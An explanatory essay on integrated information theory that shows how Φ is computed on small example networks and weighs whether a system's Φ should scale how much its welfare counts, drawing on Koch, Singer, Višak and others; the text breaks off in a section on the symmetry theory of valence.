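# Integrated information as a moral weight: should a system's Φ scale how much its welfare counts?

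## Adding up welfare, and what integrated information theory measures

Integrated information theory (IIT) is a theory of consciousness that the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi first published in 2004 and has since revised several times with colleagues at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. The theory assigns a number, Φ (phi), to a physical system in its current state and equates that number with how much consciousness the system has.

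Anyone who wants to add up the welfare of people, animals and perhaps machines has to decide how much the welfare of each should count. A measure of consciousness such as Φ seems like a natural multiplier, so that the welfare of a system with twice the Φ would count twice as much. Whether Φ is a good multiplier depends on what goes into a sum of welfare and on what Φ measures.

### Sums of welfare

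A being's welfare is how well or badly its life goes for it. On the total view, which classical utilitarians hold, one outcome is better than another if it contains a larger sum of welfare. Many people who reject this view as a complete account of ethics still give totals some weight. A health ministry choosing between a heart disease programme and a stroke programme does a rough version of the sum when it estimates how many patients each would help and by how much.

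Some philosophers think welfare consists of pleasant and unpleasant experience. Others think it consists of satisfying desires, flourishing as a member of one's kind, or having a list of goods such as friendship and knowledge. IIT is a theory of experience, so it bears most directly on welfare if welfare consists of experience. The pleasantness or unpleasantness of an experience is called its valence, which is negative for a toothache and usually positive for a warm bath.

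Adding up welfare requires a common scale. A doctor can ask two patients to rate their pain from 1 to 10, or ask how much each would pay to be rid of it. The answers are unreliable because some people understate their pain and others exaggerate it, but doctors and governments use them on the assumption that people's worst pains are roughly alike. Hens cannot answer such questions, so researchers who compare them with humans have to rely on behaviour, anatomy and the evolutionary history that the two species share. Machines do not share that history with us. If a computer had feelings, nobody could simply assume that a given amount of processing on a chip came with the same intensity of feeling as it would in a brain.

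A being's welfare range is the distance between the best and the worst welfare it can have at a time. Some kinds of being may be capable of much better and much worse states than others. So if each being is scored on its own scale, from −1 for the worst state it can be in to 1 for the best, a hen's score shows how it is doing by the standards of hens, but not how it is doing compared with a human.

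An example from the philosophical literature shows how welfare ranges affect comparisons between species. Suppose an elephant's welfare can range from −0.9 to 0.9 on a shared scale, and an ant's from −0.009 to 0.009. One elephant is 10 percent as badly off as an elephant can be, and one ant is 50 percent as badly off as an ant can be. The ant is doing far worse by the standards of its own kind. But on the shared scale, the elephant's welfare is −0.09 (10 percent of −0.9) and the ant's is −0.0045 (50 percent of −0.009), so the elephant is worse off. It would take 20 such ants for their combined welfare to equal the elephant's.

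A being's moral weight is the factor that converts its score on its own scale into an entry in the shared sum. In the example, the elephant's weight is 0.9 and the ant's is 0.009, a ratio of 100 to 1.

The weight given to a system's welfare can determine whether a reform does more good than harm. For example, a farming reform might spare 1,000 hens a loss of 0.2 each, on the hens' own scale, and lower one farmer's welfare by 0.5 on the human scale. If a hen has the same weight as a human, the hens' benefit counts as 200 and outweighs the farmer's loss, but if a hen has a thousandth of the weight, the benefit counts as only 0.2 and the reform does net harm. The two sides balance at a weight of 1/400. Nobody can observe a welfare range directly, so researchers look for a measurable quantity to stand in for it. One attraction of Φ is that its definition refers only to causes and effects among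 a system's parts, so in principle it applies to a farmer, a hen and a chip alike.

### From features of experience to features of physical systems

The reference text for the current version of the theory, IIT 4.0, is *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* by Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2023). They start from experience rather than from the brain or behaviour. They list the properties they take every conceivable experience to have, which they call axioms, and then infer what a physical system would have to be like to account for them. They call these requirements postulates.

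Someone who wakes from dreamless sleep and sees a white wall, a bed and their own body can check the axioms against that experience. The experience exists, and it exists for that person. It is this particular experience. The person sees the scene as a whole, not as separate left and right halves. The scene has borders, since it doesn't include the wall behind the person's head. It also has a structure, with the body on the bed and the bed in the room.

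| Axiom | What it claims about every experience | Matching postulate about the physical system |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | There is something | Its units can undergo and produce effects |
| Intrinsicality | It exists for itself | The units have effects on one another, within the system |
| Information | It is this specific one | The system's current state picks out one specific cause and one specific effect |
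| Integration | It is a whole | The system does this as one thing, so that cutting it into parts makes a difference |
| Exclusion | It has definite borders | One definite set of units does this, at one definite scale |
| Composition | It has a structure | Groups of units within the system have causes and effects of their own, and these overlap |

Albantakis and colleagues say that a thing exists physically if it has cause–effect power, meaning that other things can affect it and it can affect other things, regardless of what it is made of. They call the step from the axioms to the postulates an inference to a good explanation and don't claim it is a proof.

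### What a cut destroys

Tononi (2004), in *An information integration theory of consciousness*, illustrates the idea behind the measurements by comparing a camera with a brain. The sensor of a one-megapixel camera is essentially a million light-sensitive diodes. If each diode is either on or off, the sensor has 2^1,000,000 possible states, enough to enter a different one for every frame of every film ever made. But the diodes do not affect one another, so the camera would perform the same if its sensor were cut into a million pieces. Disconnecting the parts of a brain that support consciousness, by contrast, would have severe effects.

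IIT 4.0 turns this contrast into a calculation. Hendren, Grasso and colleagues (2024), in *Integrated Information Theory Wiki*, break it into six steps, which can all be carried out on a system of just two units. The steps follow the postulates in order: define a model of the system, select a candidate set of units, compute its intrinsic information, compute its integrated information, identify the set with the highest integrated information, and unfold the structure of that set.

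The two units, A and B, are each either on or off, and time advances in discrete steps. At every step, each unit takes on the state the other just had. The model of the system is a table of transition probabilities. For each state an experimenter might put the pair in, the table gives the probability of every state that could follow. The pair has four joint states, so the table has sixteen entries. If A is now on and B is off, then at the next step A is certain to be off and B on.

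The next step is to work out how much the current state settles about the following one. If someone had put the pair into one of its four states at random, "A off, B on" would have followed with a probability of ¼. Given the actual current state, the probability is 1. Albantakis and colleagues measure the difference with the formula

ii = p × log₂(p / q)

where p is the probability of the next state given the current one, and q is its probability when the current state is random. (If several next states are possible, they take the one for which ii is largest.) For the pair, ii = 1 × log₂(1 / ¼) = 2. The quantity is intrinsic information, and its unit is the ibit, short for intrinsic bit. The p in front of the logarithm lowers the value when the next state is uncertain, so adding noisy units to a system can reduce its intrinsic information.

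Cutting a connection means replacing the signal it carries with a coin toss. If A no longer receives B's state, the probability of "A off, B on" falls from 1 to ½. The same formula gives the loss, with the probability in the cut system in place of q: 1 × log₂(1 / ½) = 1 ibit. Cutting both connections lowers the probability to ¼ and raises the loss to 2 ibits.

Integrated information theory uses the cut that loses the least information per connection severed, on the principle that a system is only as unified as its weakest point. Here both cuts lose 1 ibit per connection, and the tie goes to the cut with the larger total loss. A second calculation works backwards, from the current state to its cause, and the smaller of the two results is the system integrated information, written φs ("small phi"). For this pair both results are 2, so φs is 2 ibits. If signals ran only from A to B, a cut in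 the unused direction would lose nothing, and φs would be 0.

According to IIT, only a complex is conscious. A complex is a set of units whose φs is higher than that of every other set that overlaps with it. Neither A nor B has any φs alone, so the pair is a complex. Albantakis and colleagues give an example with three noisy units, where A is off and B and C are on. A and B together have a φs of 0.17 ibits, all three units have 0.13, and A alone has 0.04. The complex is therefore A and B, and C is part of its surroundings. In principle, the search for the highest φs also determines the grain, meaning the size of the units and the length of the time step.

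### What Φ adds up

The calculation so far identifies a subject, but not the content or amount of its experience. To determine these, Albantakis and colleagues check whether each group of units inside the complex, including each single unit, has a cause and an effect within the complex that no cut can reduce to what the group's parts do separately. A group that passes, together with its cause and effect, is a distinction. The distinction's own integrated information, φd, is how much is lost under the least damaging cut.

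In the copying pair, A has a cause (B was on a moment ago) and an effect (B will be on a moment from now). Cutting A off from B lowers the probability of each from 1 to ½, so A's φd is 1 ibit. B also has a φd of 1 ibit, and its cause and effect are states of A. The pair has only these two distinctions, because the joint effect of A and B divides without loss into A's effect on B and B's effect on A. The noisy pair from the three-unit network has three distinctions, because its A and B also jointly have an irreducible cause and an irreducible effect.

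Distinctions are related when their causes or effects overlap, meaning that they concern the same units in the same states. Each relation also has a value, φr. To calculate it, we divide each related distinction's φd evenly among the units that its cause and effect cover, and count only the share that falls on the overlap. The smallest such share is φr. A single distinction can also have a relation with itself, if its cause and effect overlap. In the copying pair, A's cause and A's effect are both B being on. The overlap is complete, so φr is 1 ibit, and B's self-relation has the same value.

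Φ, or structure integrated information, is the sum of all these values:

Φ = Σ φd + Σ φr

For the copying pair that makes 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4 ibits.

In a human mind, the distinctions and relations should correspond to things the person can notice. Grasso, Hendren and Tononi (2026), in *Consciousness as Intrinsic Structure*, use the example of seeing a hand on a book, where the hand and the book are distinctions and the hand's being on the book is a relation. They hold that the shape of the whole structure accounts for the quality of an experience, or why it feels the way it does, while the structure's Φ gives the quantity. Zaeemzadeh and Tononi (2024), in *Upper bounds for integrated information*, describe this quantity as how much an entity exists for itself.

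"An experience" is also a technical term here. Grasso and colleagues use it for the shortest moment of experience, so a value of Φ belongs to one system in one state at one moment and changes with the state. Albantakis and colleagues show this with a network of five units whose Φ is initially 22.26 ibits. Switching one particular unit off lowers Φ somewhat, although the number of distinctions stays at 23. Fixing that unit in the off position, so that it could not have been on, shrinks the complex to four units and lowers Φ to 3.35. On this account, a silent neuron contributes to an experience if it could have fired, but not if it is disabled.

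All these networks are tiny because researchers can carry out the full calculation only for idealised systems of a few units. The number of groups, cuts and overlaps grows very rapidly as units are added.

### Two numbers with two jobs

φs and Φ are easy to run together, and a sum of welfare would go wrong if they were. Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated information theory*, describe the division of labour from outside the theory's home group: φs identifies where in a system there is consciousness, and Φ gives its overall amount. In a welfare sum, φs would decide which systems get an entry at all. Φ is the candidate for the size of the weight.

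φs and Φ can rank systems in opposite orders. Albantakis and colleagues describe a ring of six units, each of which copies its neighbour with a little noise. It has a φs of 1.74 ibits and a Φ of 7.65, while the five-unit network with a Φ of 22.26 has a φs of only 1.1. The ring is more tightly unified, going by φs, but it has about a third as much Φ because only its single units specify distinctions, and few of those distinctions overlap. The five-unit network has connections running in many directions, with 23 distinctions and 13,740 relations among them. Φ can also differ between systems with the same φs. Two three-unit circuits both have a φs of exactly 2 ibits, but one has a Φ of 21.01 and the other has a Φ of 3.64.

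Older texts need some care because the meaning of Φ has changed. In 2004, Tononi used Φ for the information that can pass between the two halves of a system's weakest two-way split. He used this single measure of the system's capacity both to identify complexes and to measure their consciousness. Oizumi, Albantakis and Tononi (2014), in *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness*, shifted attention to the whole structure of causes and effects in a system's current state. The 2023 version defined Φ as the sum over distinctions and relations, and φs remained the measure that depends on cutting the system.

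φs has changed again since then. Mayner, Marshall and Tononi (2025), in *Intrinsic cause-effect power*, argue that a system can make a difference to itself only if it leaves more than one possibility open. They add a quantity called intrinsic differentiation, −log₂ p, where p is again the probability of the specified state, and they do not allow φs to exceed it. If the next state is certain, p is 1 and the new quantity is 0. A single unit that keeps its state with probability p now has its highest φs, 0.427 ibits, when p is 0.744; perfect reliability gives it none. Work from 2026 has taken up the new definition, as *System-level nonequivalence between integrated information and expected free energy* (2026) shows. Under it the copying pair has a φs of 0 and is no longer a complex, and so do the two three-unit circuits, which are also fully deterministic. A little unreliability in the copying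 would make the pair a subject again.

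## The proposal to weight welfare by Φ

The proposal is to judge outcomes by their Φ-weighted sum of welfare:

W = Σ w(Φi) · hi · ti

The index i runs over all conscious subjects. The level hᵢ is subject i's score on its own scale from −1 to 1, and tᵢ is how long it stays at that level. The weighting function w turns the subject's Φ into a moral weight. In the simplest version, w(Φ) = Φ. Only the ratios between weights matter, so a typical waking human's weight can be set to 1.

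Suppose a hen has a hundredth of a human's Φ, though nobody has measured either. A person at −0.5 for two hours adds 1 × −0.5 × 2 = −1 to the sum. A hen at −0.9 for 100 hours adds 0.01 × −0.9 × 100 = −0.9. So four days of nearly the worst misery a hen can feel would count slightly less than the person's two hours at −0.5.

A system's Φ changes with its state, so the weight given to its welfare changes too. If a man's Φ halves as he becomes drowsy, each minute of his backache counts half as much as before, even if the pain is at the same point on his own scale. To add up his welfare over a day, we would have to divide the day into periods short enough for Φ to stay roughly constant in each.

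### What the weight could mean

People could agree on this formula and disagree about why Φ is in it.

Some might treat Φ as a multiplier of moral status, so that beings with a higher Φ matter more. If a mouse and a person were in equally intense pain for equally long, the person's pain would then count for more, although it would feel no worse. The philosopher Shelly Kagan defends a hierarchy of moral status in *How to Count Animals* (2019), but bases it on psychological capacities, not Φ.

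Others might hold that equal pains count equally, and use Φ to estimate a being's welfare range, or how intense its pains and pleasures can get. This depends on the empirical assumption that Φ tracks welfare ranges, and anyone who found a better guide to them would use that instead. It also fits the formula awkwardly, because a welfare range covers all the states a being could be in, while Φ describes its current state. We would need a representative value, such as a species' average Φ when awake, which would give the drowsy man's backache its full weight.

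The weight could also measure how much experience there is. A bathtub of water at 40 degrees holds more heat than a cup of water at the same temperature. Similarly, a large experience might contain more pain than a small one, even if the pain is equally intense in both.

These readings can give different answers. Suppose a person's welfare range is 10 times a mouse's, the person's Φ is 100 times the mouse's, and both are at −0.5. Using Φ to estimate the ratio of their welfare ranges would give 100, when the true ratio is 10. If Φ instead measures the amount of experience, the person's pain is 10 times as intense and there is 100 times as much of it, so it should count 1,000 times as much. The formula has no separate factor for welfare range, so on this reading a weight equal to Φ is correct only if all beings have the same welfare range.

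### The argument from the amount of experience

The best case for the proposal treats Φ as an amount:

1. Welfare counts in proportion to how much of it is experienced.
2. The amount of experience a subject has is its Φ.
3. So, at the same relative level, welfare counts in proportion to Φ.

People who add up welfare already accept the first premise for duration and for the number of people. They count two hours of toothache as twice as bad as one, and two people with toothache as twice as bad as one person. The argument extends the premise to a third quantity, the amount of consciousness in a single experience at a single moment.

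It is unsettled whether there is such a third way. The Global Priorities Institute's research agenda, *Mind and Value*, includes the question of whether pains of the same intensity could differ in how conscious they are in a way that affects how bad they are. One reason to think so is that pain stops mattering, as pain, once an anaesthetic has made the patient unconscious. If consciousness fades by degrees, it would be odd for the pain to stay fully bad until consciousness is gone and then suddenly not be bad at all. The obvious reply is that a fading pain also becomes less intense, which already explains why it matters less. It is hard to say what a pain would be like if it hurt just as much but was only half as conscious, and the patient would presumably want just as much to be rid of it.

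There is also a gap between the premises. The first is about the amount of welfare and the second is about the amount of experience. Someone with a toothache who walks from a dark room into a crowded market sees, hears and smells much more, and on IIT's account their Φ may well go up. They don't have more toothache. To close the gap, the argument needs a further premise, which is that the amount of welfare in an experience grows in step with the whole experience. This has some plausibility for moods. Grief can affect how the street looks and how music sounds, so a person who experiences more may have more that is coloured by grief. It is much less plausible for a stubbed toe. (Whether IIT gives pleasure and pain any place in its structures is a further problem.)

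The second premise seems to hold if IIT is true, because the theory identifies the quantity of an experience with Φ. But "amount of experience" is ambiguous. In *Consciousness*, Tononi and Koch (2014) call an earlier version of Φ both the quantity and the level of consciousness, and they expect the richness of experience to grow with it. Quantity, level and richness are different things, and a moral argument must use the same one throughout.

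Doctors use "level of consciousness" for a scale that runs from deep coma to normal alertness. Páleník (2024), in *What does it mean for consciousness to be multidimensional?*, reviews the literature on such scales and concludes that IIT's Φ differs from the clinical level. Φ isn't tied to any particular function or feature of experience, and IIT's proponents accept that a grid of simple logic gates could have an arbitrarily large Φ while processing a single on-or-off input, or nothing at all. So even if a half-conscious patient suffers less than an alert one, it doesn't follow that a system with lower Φ suffers less than one with higher Φ.

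Richness is closer to what the current Φ measures, since Φ is a sum over distinctions and relations. The problem here is the first premise. A severe migraine can crowd out nearly everything else a person might notice. That makes the experience poorer, at least in the ordinary sense, but nobody would say the migraine matters less as a result. If Φ also fell in such states, the weight would shrink just when the suffering was worst.

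Philosophers also disagree about whether one being can be more conscious than another. Páleník describes an argument by the philosopher Tim Bayne and colleagues that conscious states vary along several dimensions and so can't be put in a single order. On psychedelic drugs, for example, perception and imagination seem to become richer while attention and the will tend to be impaired. Critics, among them the philosopher Andrew Lee, reply that some pairs of states could still be ordered, and that whether all of them can be depends on how many ways of combining the dimensions are legitimate. A three-dimensional shape, for example, still has a single volume. IIT in effect chooses one way of combining the dimensions, the sum that defines Φ. This gives a definite ranking, but anyone who wants to use Φ as a moral weight still has to explain why this sum is the one that matters.

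Φ could serve as a moral weight even if some objections to IIT are right. Two philosophers raise such objections in reviews of *The Feeling of Life Itself* (2019), a book on the theory by the neuroscientist Christof Koch. Philip Goff, in *The Integrated Information Theory*, argues that a purely mathematical and causal vocabulary can describe the structure of an experience but leaves out its qualities, such as the blueness of blue. A colour-blind scientist could learn everything about the causal structure and still not know what seeing red is like. Matthew Owen, in *Conscious Matter and Matters of Conscience*, doubts that an experience could be identical to a causal structure, because people know their own experiences directly and most of them know almost nothing about the causal interactions in their brains. Both may be right, and Φ could still rise and fall with the amount of experience,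 which is all that a weight requires, just as thermometers worked before anyone knew what heat was. But a defender of Φ who claims only this correlation needs evidence for it and can no longer appeal to IIT's claim that an experience is identical to a causal structure.

### Counting intensity twice

The earlier example of the elephant and the ant shows what happens if Φ is applied at the wrong point in the calculation. On a shared scale, the elephant's welfare was −0.09 and the ant's was −0.0045, so 20 ants had the same total welfare as one elephant. Those figures already reflect the assumption that an elephant's feelings can be 100 times as intense as an ant's.

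If the elephant also has 100 times the ant's Φ, and the ant's Φ is set to 1, also multiplying by Φ changes the elephant's entry to −9 and leaves the ant's at −0.0045. It then takes 2,000 ants to balance the elephant. If the reason for multiplying by Φ was that beings with more Φ feel more intensely, this calculation counts the same factor of 100 twice.

The mistake could also happen with a single patient. Suppose that a sedative halves a woman's Φ and that her pain drops from 8 to 4 on a scale where 8 is twice as bad as 4. If her waking Φ is set to 1, multiplying her pain ratings by her Φ gives 8 × 1 = 8 before the drug and 4 × 0.5 = 2 after it. The weighted figure falls by three quarters, although her pain has only halved.

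Someone who takes Φ to measure an amount can reply that we also multiply intensity by duration, and nobody calls that double counting. This reply works if amount and intensity are separate, as duration and intensity are. The woman's Φ would have to be able to halve while her pain stayed at 8, and we would need a reason to think the pain was then only half as bad. She couldn't tell us whether it was, because she would report the same pain as before. If Φ is instead a multiplier of moral status, the double-counting objection doesn't apply, but anyone who uses Φ this way has to defend giving equal pains unequal weight.

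This is why the formula uses h measured on each being's own scale. Once the levels are on a shared scale, a Φ that stands in for the welfare range is redundant.

### Koch's ladder

No writer close to this proposal states it in this form, though Koch probably comes nearest. In the closing chapter of *The Feeling of Life Itself*, Koch bases moral status on consciousness rather than on being human, and draws ethical lessons from IIT's prediction that all cellular life might be conscious. Koch argues that people should stop thinking of themselves as the centre of the ethical universe and should become vegetarians. Owen describes the result as a "moral ladder based on consciousness", and notes that Koch admits it has no rung for things that aren't conscious, such as an ecosystem.

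In *Where Is Consciousness?*, an article adapted from the book, Koch links the ladder to Φ, saying that the larger a system's Φ, the more conscious it is. He says other mammals also feel pain and pleasure, though perhaps less richly than humans do, and that this richness diminishes further as nervous systems become simpler. He is more explicit in the Sentientism podcast interview *Christof Koch and IIT*. Asked about trade-offs between kinds of sentient being, he says that humans are "vastly more conscious" than dogs or fish, and that IIT provides a natural scale for such comparisons.

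This is a ranking, and Koch doesn't multiply a creature's suffering by its Φ or give any other way to work out how many hens would count as much as one farmer. The ethical principle in the interview is to minimise the suffering of all creatures that can experience anything. Koch gave up meat after the death of a beloved dog, when it no longer seemed right to grieve for her and eat lambs and pigs. A person could reach that decision with almost any weights, provided the animals' weights weren't tiny.

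Owen's main reply to the chapter is that nothing ethical follows from IIT alone. If the theory is true, animals and perhaps other forms of life are conscious, but deciding how to treat them requires a further account of values, rights and duties, which Owen thinks Judeo-Christian theism can supply. The logical point is correct, and it applies to every scientific theory. For example, no finding about pain receptors shows by itself that hurting people is wrong. But Owen's point doesn't refute the proposal, because the argument from amount includes the moral premise that welfare counts in proportion to how much of it is experienced. Someone can accept that premise with or without a theology. Owen's reply does rule out deriving the weights from physics alone and presenting them as a scientific result.

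One possible argument for weighting welfare by Φ draws on IIT's claims about existence. Tononi and Koch write that a system with a larger Φ can lay claim to existing "in a fuller sense" than one with a smaller Φ. If a human exists more fully than a hen, perhaps the human matters more. In IIT, a system exists more fully when it has more causal power over itself that doesn't reduce to the power of its parts, and it is not obvious why that should make a headache more important. Even if existing for oneself were valuable, it would be natural to add that value separately rather than multiply welfare by it. Multiplying would make a being's good moments count as better and its bad moments as worse, so a mind's agony would be a greater evil because the mind had more of something valuable.

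Arturo Macías, who has written about consciousness and animal ethics, regards IIT as the best available theory of consciousness and ties moral weight to the intensity of conscious experience. Macías objects that published tables of moral weights often treat consciousness as proportional to brain mass, giving ten animals with 100-gram brains about the same total weight as one animal with a one-kilogram brain. Macías thinks consciousness grows much faster than brain size because it depends on how matter is organised into larger and more complex structures. If moral weight grew with the square of brain mass, for instance, the ten small animals together would have a tenth of the large animal's moral weight.

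Macías does not calculate Φ or propose it as the weight, and bases the steep growth on intuition, arguing that nobody can observe another being's consciousness. Macías also concedes that pain and pleasure are simple functions, so large vertebrates probably feel direct physical pain about as intensely as humans do, and the growth may level off there. If so, brain complexity might multiply some parts of welfare but not physical pain, which is a large part of what matters when comparing a cow's welfare with a farmer's.

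The essay *on moral scaling laws*, which does not use Φ, describes how other assumptions lead to other curves, without endorsing any. If feelings come from many small parts of a brain working independently, moral weight should grow in proportion to the number of parts. If they come from interactions between different kinds of part, it could grow with the square or the cube. It would grow exponentially if every subsystem that would be conscious on its own still counts when it is part of a larger brain. IIT's exclusion postulate rules out this argument for exponential growth because it allows only one subject among overlapping systems, but Φ might still grow steeply for other reasons.

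### Equal interests and equal capacities

The best-known alternative is Peter Singer's principle of equal consideration, which gives similar interests equal weight no matter whose they are. Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Boundaries of Consideration*, quotes Singer's claim that sentience is "the only defensible boundary of concern for the interests of others". Singer uses "sentience" to mean the capacity to suffer or to enjoy things, whereas Koch uses it in the interview to mean the capacity to have any experience at all. A being that saw colours but felt neither pleasure nor pain would therefore be sentient in Koch's sense but not in Singer's.

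Singer's principle rules out Φ as a multiplier of status, since that would discount a mouse's pain even when it was as bad as a human's. The principle does allow welfare ranges to differ between beings. In one of Singer's examples, a slap that would make a baby cry barely bothers a horse, which has thicker skin. There must be some harder blow that would hurt the horse as much, and that blow would be just as wrong. A utilitarian who follows Singer could therefore use Φ to estimate how much a blow hurts, if there were evidence that Φ tracked the intensity of pain.

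Equal consideration is hardest to give up among humans. Tononi and Koch expect consciousness to become richer as a baby grows into an adult, and to wane with drowsiness and with dementia in old age. Koch adds in his article that it increases as people come to appreciate novels, sports and art. If welfare were weighted by Φ, an adult's pain at −0.5 would count for more than a baby's pain at −0.5, and a well-read woman's toothache would count for more than an equally painful one before she learned to read. Some of this might be acceptable if babies had milder pains, but nothing in what Tononi and Koch say enriches consciousness suggests that they do, and reading novels doesn't seem to make toothaches worse.

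Tatjana Višak goes further than Singer, arguing in *Capacity for Welfare across Species* (2022) that beings with very different minds can have the same capacity for welfare, so that a mouse and a human who are each doing as well as they can are equally well off. Every weight in the sum is then 1, and W is Σ hi · ti. Her view has some support, since a mouse isn't deprived by being unable to follow a game of chess. But if welfare consists of pleasant and unpleasant experience, a mouse's best moments may still feel less good than a human's, and settling this would require evidence about mice.

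With equal weights, the hens in the farming example would win by 200 to 0.5. Insects would be a much bigger issue because there are so many of them. *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, a review of three recent books on moral concern for animals and machines, warns of a reorientation of ethics that "radically deprioritizes humanity". Levy (2024), in *Consciousness Ain’t All That*, objects that accounts based on consciousness can't explain why species seem to differ in moral status, and suggests basing moral concern on what a mind can do. Weighting by Φ would allow for differences of degree, though Levy would presumably say that Φ is the wrong property to base them on.

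A weight that grows with Φ would appeal to someone who worries that insects' welfare could outweigh humans' because there are so many insects. But wanting human welfare to count most isn't evidence that Φ measures anything morally important. The weight also wouldn't reliably ensure this, since it would rank humans below anything with a much higher Φ.

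## Whether Φ says anything about pleasure and pain

In the Φ-weighted sum, Φ affects only the size of an entry. The welfare level h determines whether the entry is good or bad, and if h is 0, the entry is 0 no matter how large Φ is. Using the formula therefore requires a way to find h. We can't ask a hen or a chip how it feels, as we can with people, so it would be very useful if IIT could tell us h.

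### Why Φ has no sign

Φ is the sum of the φd values of a system's distinctions and the φr values of its relations, and none of these values can be negative. The distinctions and relations that make up a toothache therefore raise Φ, as do those that make up the pleasure of a warm bath.

An experience's Φ doesn't indicate whether it is pleasant, unpleasant or neutral. Agony, delight and idly looking at the ceiling could all have a Φ of 1,000.

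In IIT, the shape of an experience's structure accounts for how the experience feels, including whether it is pleasant or painful. If the theory is right, agony and delight must have differently shaped structures, and someone who had both structures and knew what to look for could tell them apart. Adding up the φ values to get Φ loses that information.

We could refine this by weighting a pain by only its own part of the structure. In IIT, each content of an experience corresponds to a substructure, which Tononi's group calls a Φ-fold. If we summed φ over the pain's fold alone, a toothache would no longer get more weight when the person walked into a crowded market. But relations bind a knee pain to the felt space of the body, and we would have to decide whether those relations are part of the pain. The sum might also reflect how widespread a pain is rather than how much it hurts. For example,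 a mild sunburn across the whole back could have a larger fold than the pain of a dentist's drill on a nerve.

### What IIT's authors have worked out

Grasso and colleagues compare their work on the contents of experience to chemistry, which explains a huge variety of compounds with a few elements and kinds of bond. Their most developed account is of space. When we look at a page, we see regions of it, large and small, which they call spots. A spot corresponds to a distinction whose cause and effect cover the same units, as A's did in the copying pair. Larger spots include smaller ones, neighbouring spots overlap, and overlapping spots fuse into a larger spot that contains both and nothing else. They argue that a grid of units with connections running both ways, like the one in early visual cortex, would specify a structure with these properties. They explain felt time in a similar way, using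 one-way connections to give it a direction. A third account, of how we recognise objects, is still being developed.

Grasso and colleagues have no comparable account of pain. They list the painfulness of a prick alongside the green of grass and the pitch of a tone, as qualities that people can compare (red is closer to orange than to blue) but can't break into parts by introspection. They conjecture that each such quality corresponds to a small structure, a kernel, which a tightly interconnected group of neurons specifies. They propose to start from the neurons and work back to the feeling. They also suggest that a bee sting may combine a burning quality, a place on the body, a duration, an urge to withdraw and "a negative valence". They don't say what the negative valence consists of, and they call this part of the theory "an open research program". Tononi's group still had no account of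 valence as of August 2026.

IIT's axioms don't cover pleasure and pain either. In *A Consciousness-First Approach to What Exists*, Tononi and Boly (2025) distinguish the essential properties of experience, which every experience has, from accidental ones, which an experience may lack. They count pain and emotion as accidental because we can conceive of experiences without them. A system can therefore meet all of IIT's requirements for consciousness without feeling anything pleasant or unpleasant.

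Even a finished account of pain might leave valence unexplained. People with pain asymbolia, a rare result of brain damage, report that they feel pain but that it doesn't bother them. If we take these reports at face value, the sensation of pain and its unpleasantness are separate, and a kernel for the first would not explain the second. The account of space identifies the connections responsible and predicts that changing them will change how far apart two points look. An account of valence would likewise have to identify the feature that makes a burn unpleasant and predict how to remove the unpleasantness while leaving the burning sensation.

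### Four test cases

Since Φ doesn't contain valence, the remaining question is whether a higher Φ at least means that more is at stake.

On IIT's account, a severe migraine might not lower a person's Φ, even though it seems to push everything else out of their mind. Melanie Boly (2026), in *Human consciousness and cognition go hand in hand*, separates experience from cognition, the processing behind purposeful behaviour, and says that in intense pain raw experience briefly overwhelms cognition. A patient who can't follow a conversation may still have the structure behind their visual field. Suppose their Φ drops from 100 to 95 while their welfare level falls from 0.2 to −0.8. With a weight equal to Φ, their entry in the sum goes from 20 to −76. If their Φ had risen to 105, the entry would be −84. Almost all of the change comes from the welfare level. It is also hard to see why a patient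 with a Φ of 105 should get the last painkiller ahead of a patient with a Φ of 95 who is in equally bad pain.

Some advanced meditators report a state of "pure presence", which Boly describes as vivid awareness without thoughts, objects or a sense of self. Researchers have linked this state to a widespread drop in activity in the cortex and the thalamus. They rely on reports given afterwards, because nobody can signal the state while it lasts. IIT allows Φ to be high in this state, because quiet neurons that could have fired still contribute to the structure that Φ measures. If consciousness depended on the amount of brain activity instead, the meditators should have very little of it.

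The value of pure presence for a meditator's welfare depends partly on whether it is pleasant. If it is deeply peaceful, it is one of the better cases for weighting by Φ, because the peace would pervade the whole experience, as a mood does, and a larger experience might contain more of it. If the state is neutral, interrupting it takes nothing pleasant from the meditator, and doubling their Φ wouldn't change that. People spend years learning to reach pure presence, so they clearly value it, but they may value it for the calm or insight they expect afterwards.

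A walk down a busy street is a more ordinary example of a rich experience. Boly lists the colours, contours, movement, people, animals and cars that a walker sees at once, most of which the walker could never report. Suppose the walker has no feelings about any of it. If a van hides half the street for a second, the walker loses a great deal of detail but isn't harmed. (On IIT's account, Φ may not even fall by much, since Tononi and Boly hold that even an experience of darkness and silence must have an immensely rich structure.) A richer scene contains more things that could please or annoy the walker, but until one of them does, the walker's welfare from the scene is zero, and multiplying it by Φ leaves it at zero.

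The last case is a simple animal in extreme pain. Joshua Shepherd, in *Consciousness and Moral Status* (2018), compares the misery of a diner who decides against the lobster with that of a lobster boiled alive. Suppose that lobsters are conscious, that a lobster has a thousandth of a human's Φ, and that a minute in the pot is the worst a lobster can feel. That minute enters the sum as −0.001, the same as a minute of very slight regret for the diner. This could be right if a lobster's worst pain is very faint, but a low Φ is not evidence of faint pain unless somebody shows that Φ tracks intensity.

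The lobster may suffer less than a person would, because it probably doesn't dread the pot beforehand, and dread is a large part of what people suffer. But Levy points out that a patient can take comfort in knowing that a painful treatment will soon be over, and an animal that can't understand this may suffer more intensely. Both points depend on what the animal can anticipate and understand, not on its Φ.

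### Symmetry as a measure of pleasure

The best-known attempt to calculate valence from the structure of an experience comes from Michael Edward Johnson, a philosopher and neuroscientist. His short book *Principia Qualia* (2016) inspired the founding of the Qualia Research Institute (QRI) two years later, according to QRI's wiki page *PrincipiaQualia*. Johnson thinks that pleasure and pain look messy in the human brain but will prove simple at the right level of description, and that the same rule for calculating valence will hold for animals, aliens and machines.

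QRI's *Symmetry Theory of Valence* holds that some mathematical object describes each moment of consciousness, and that the object's symmetry determines how pleasant the moment is. In mathematics, a symmetry is a change that leaves an object as it was. A square has eight symmetries, four rotations (including the one that does nothing) and four reflections. A triangle with three unequal sides has only the rotation that does nothing. If the object is IIT's cause-effect structure, a symmetry would be a way of swapping its distinctions that left every φ value and relation in place. The more such swaps a structure allowed, the better the experience would feel.

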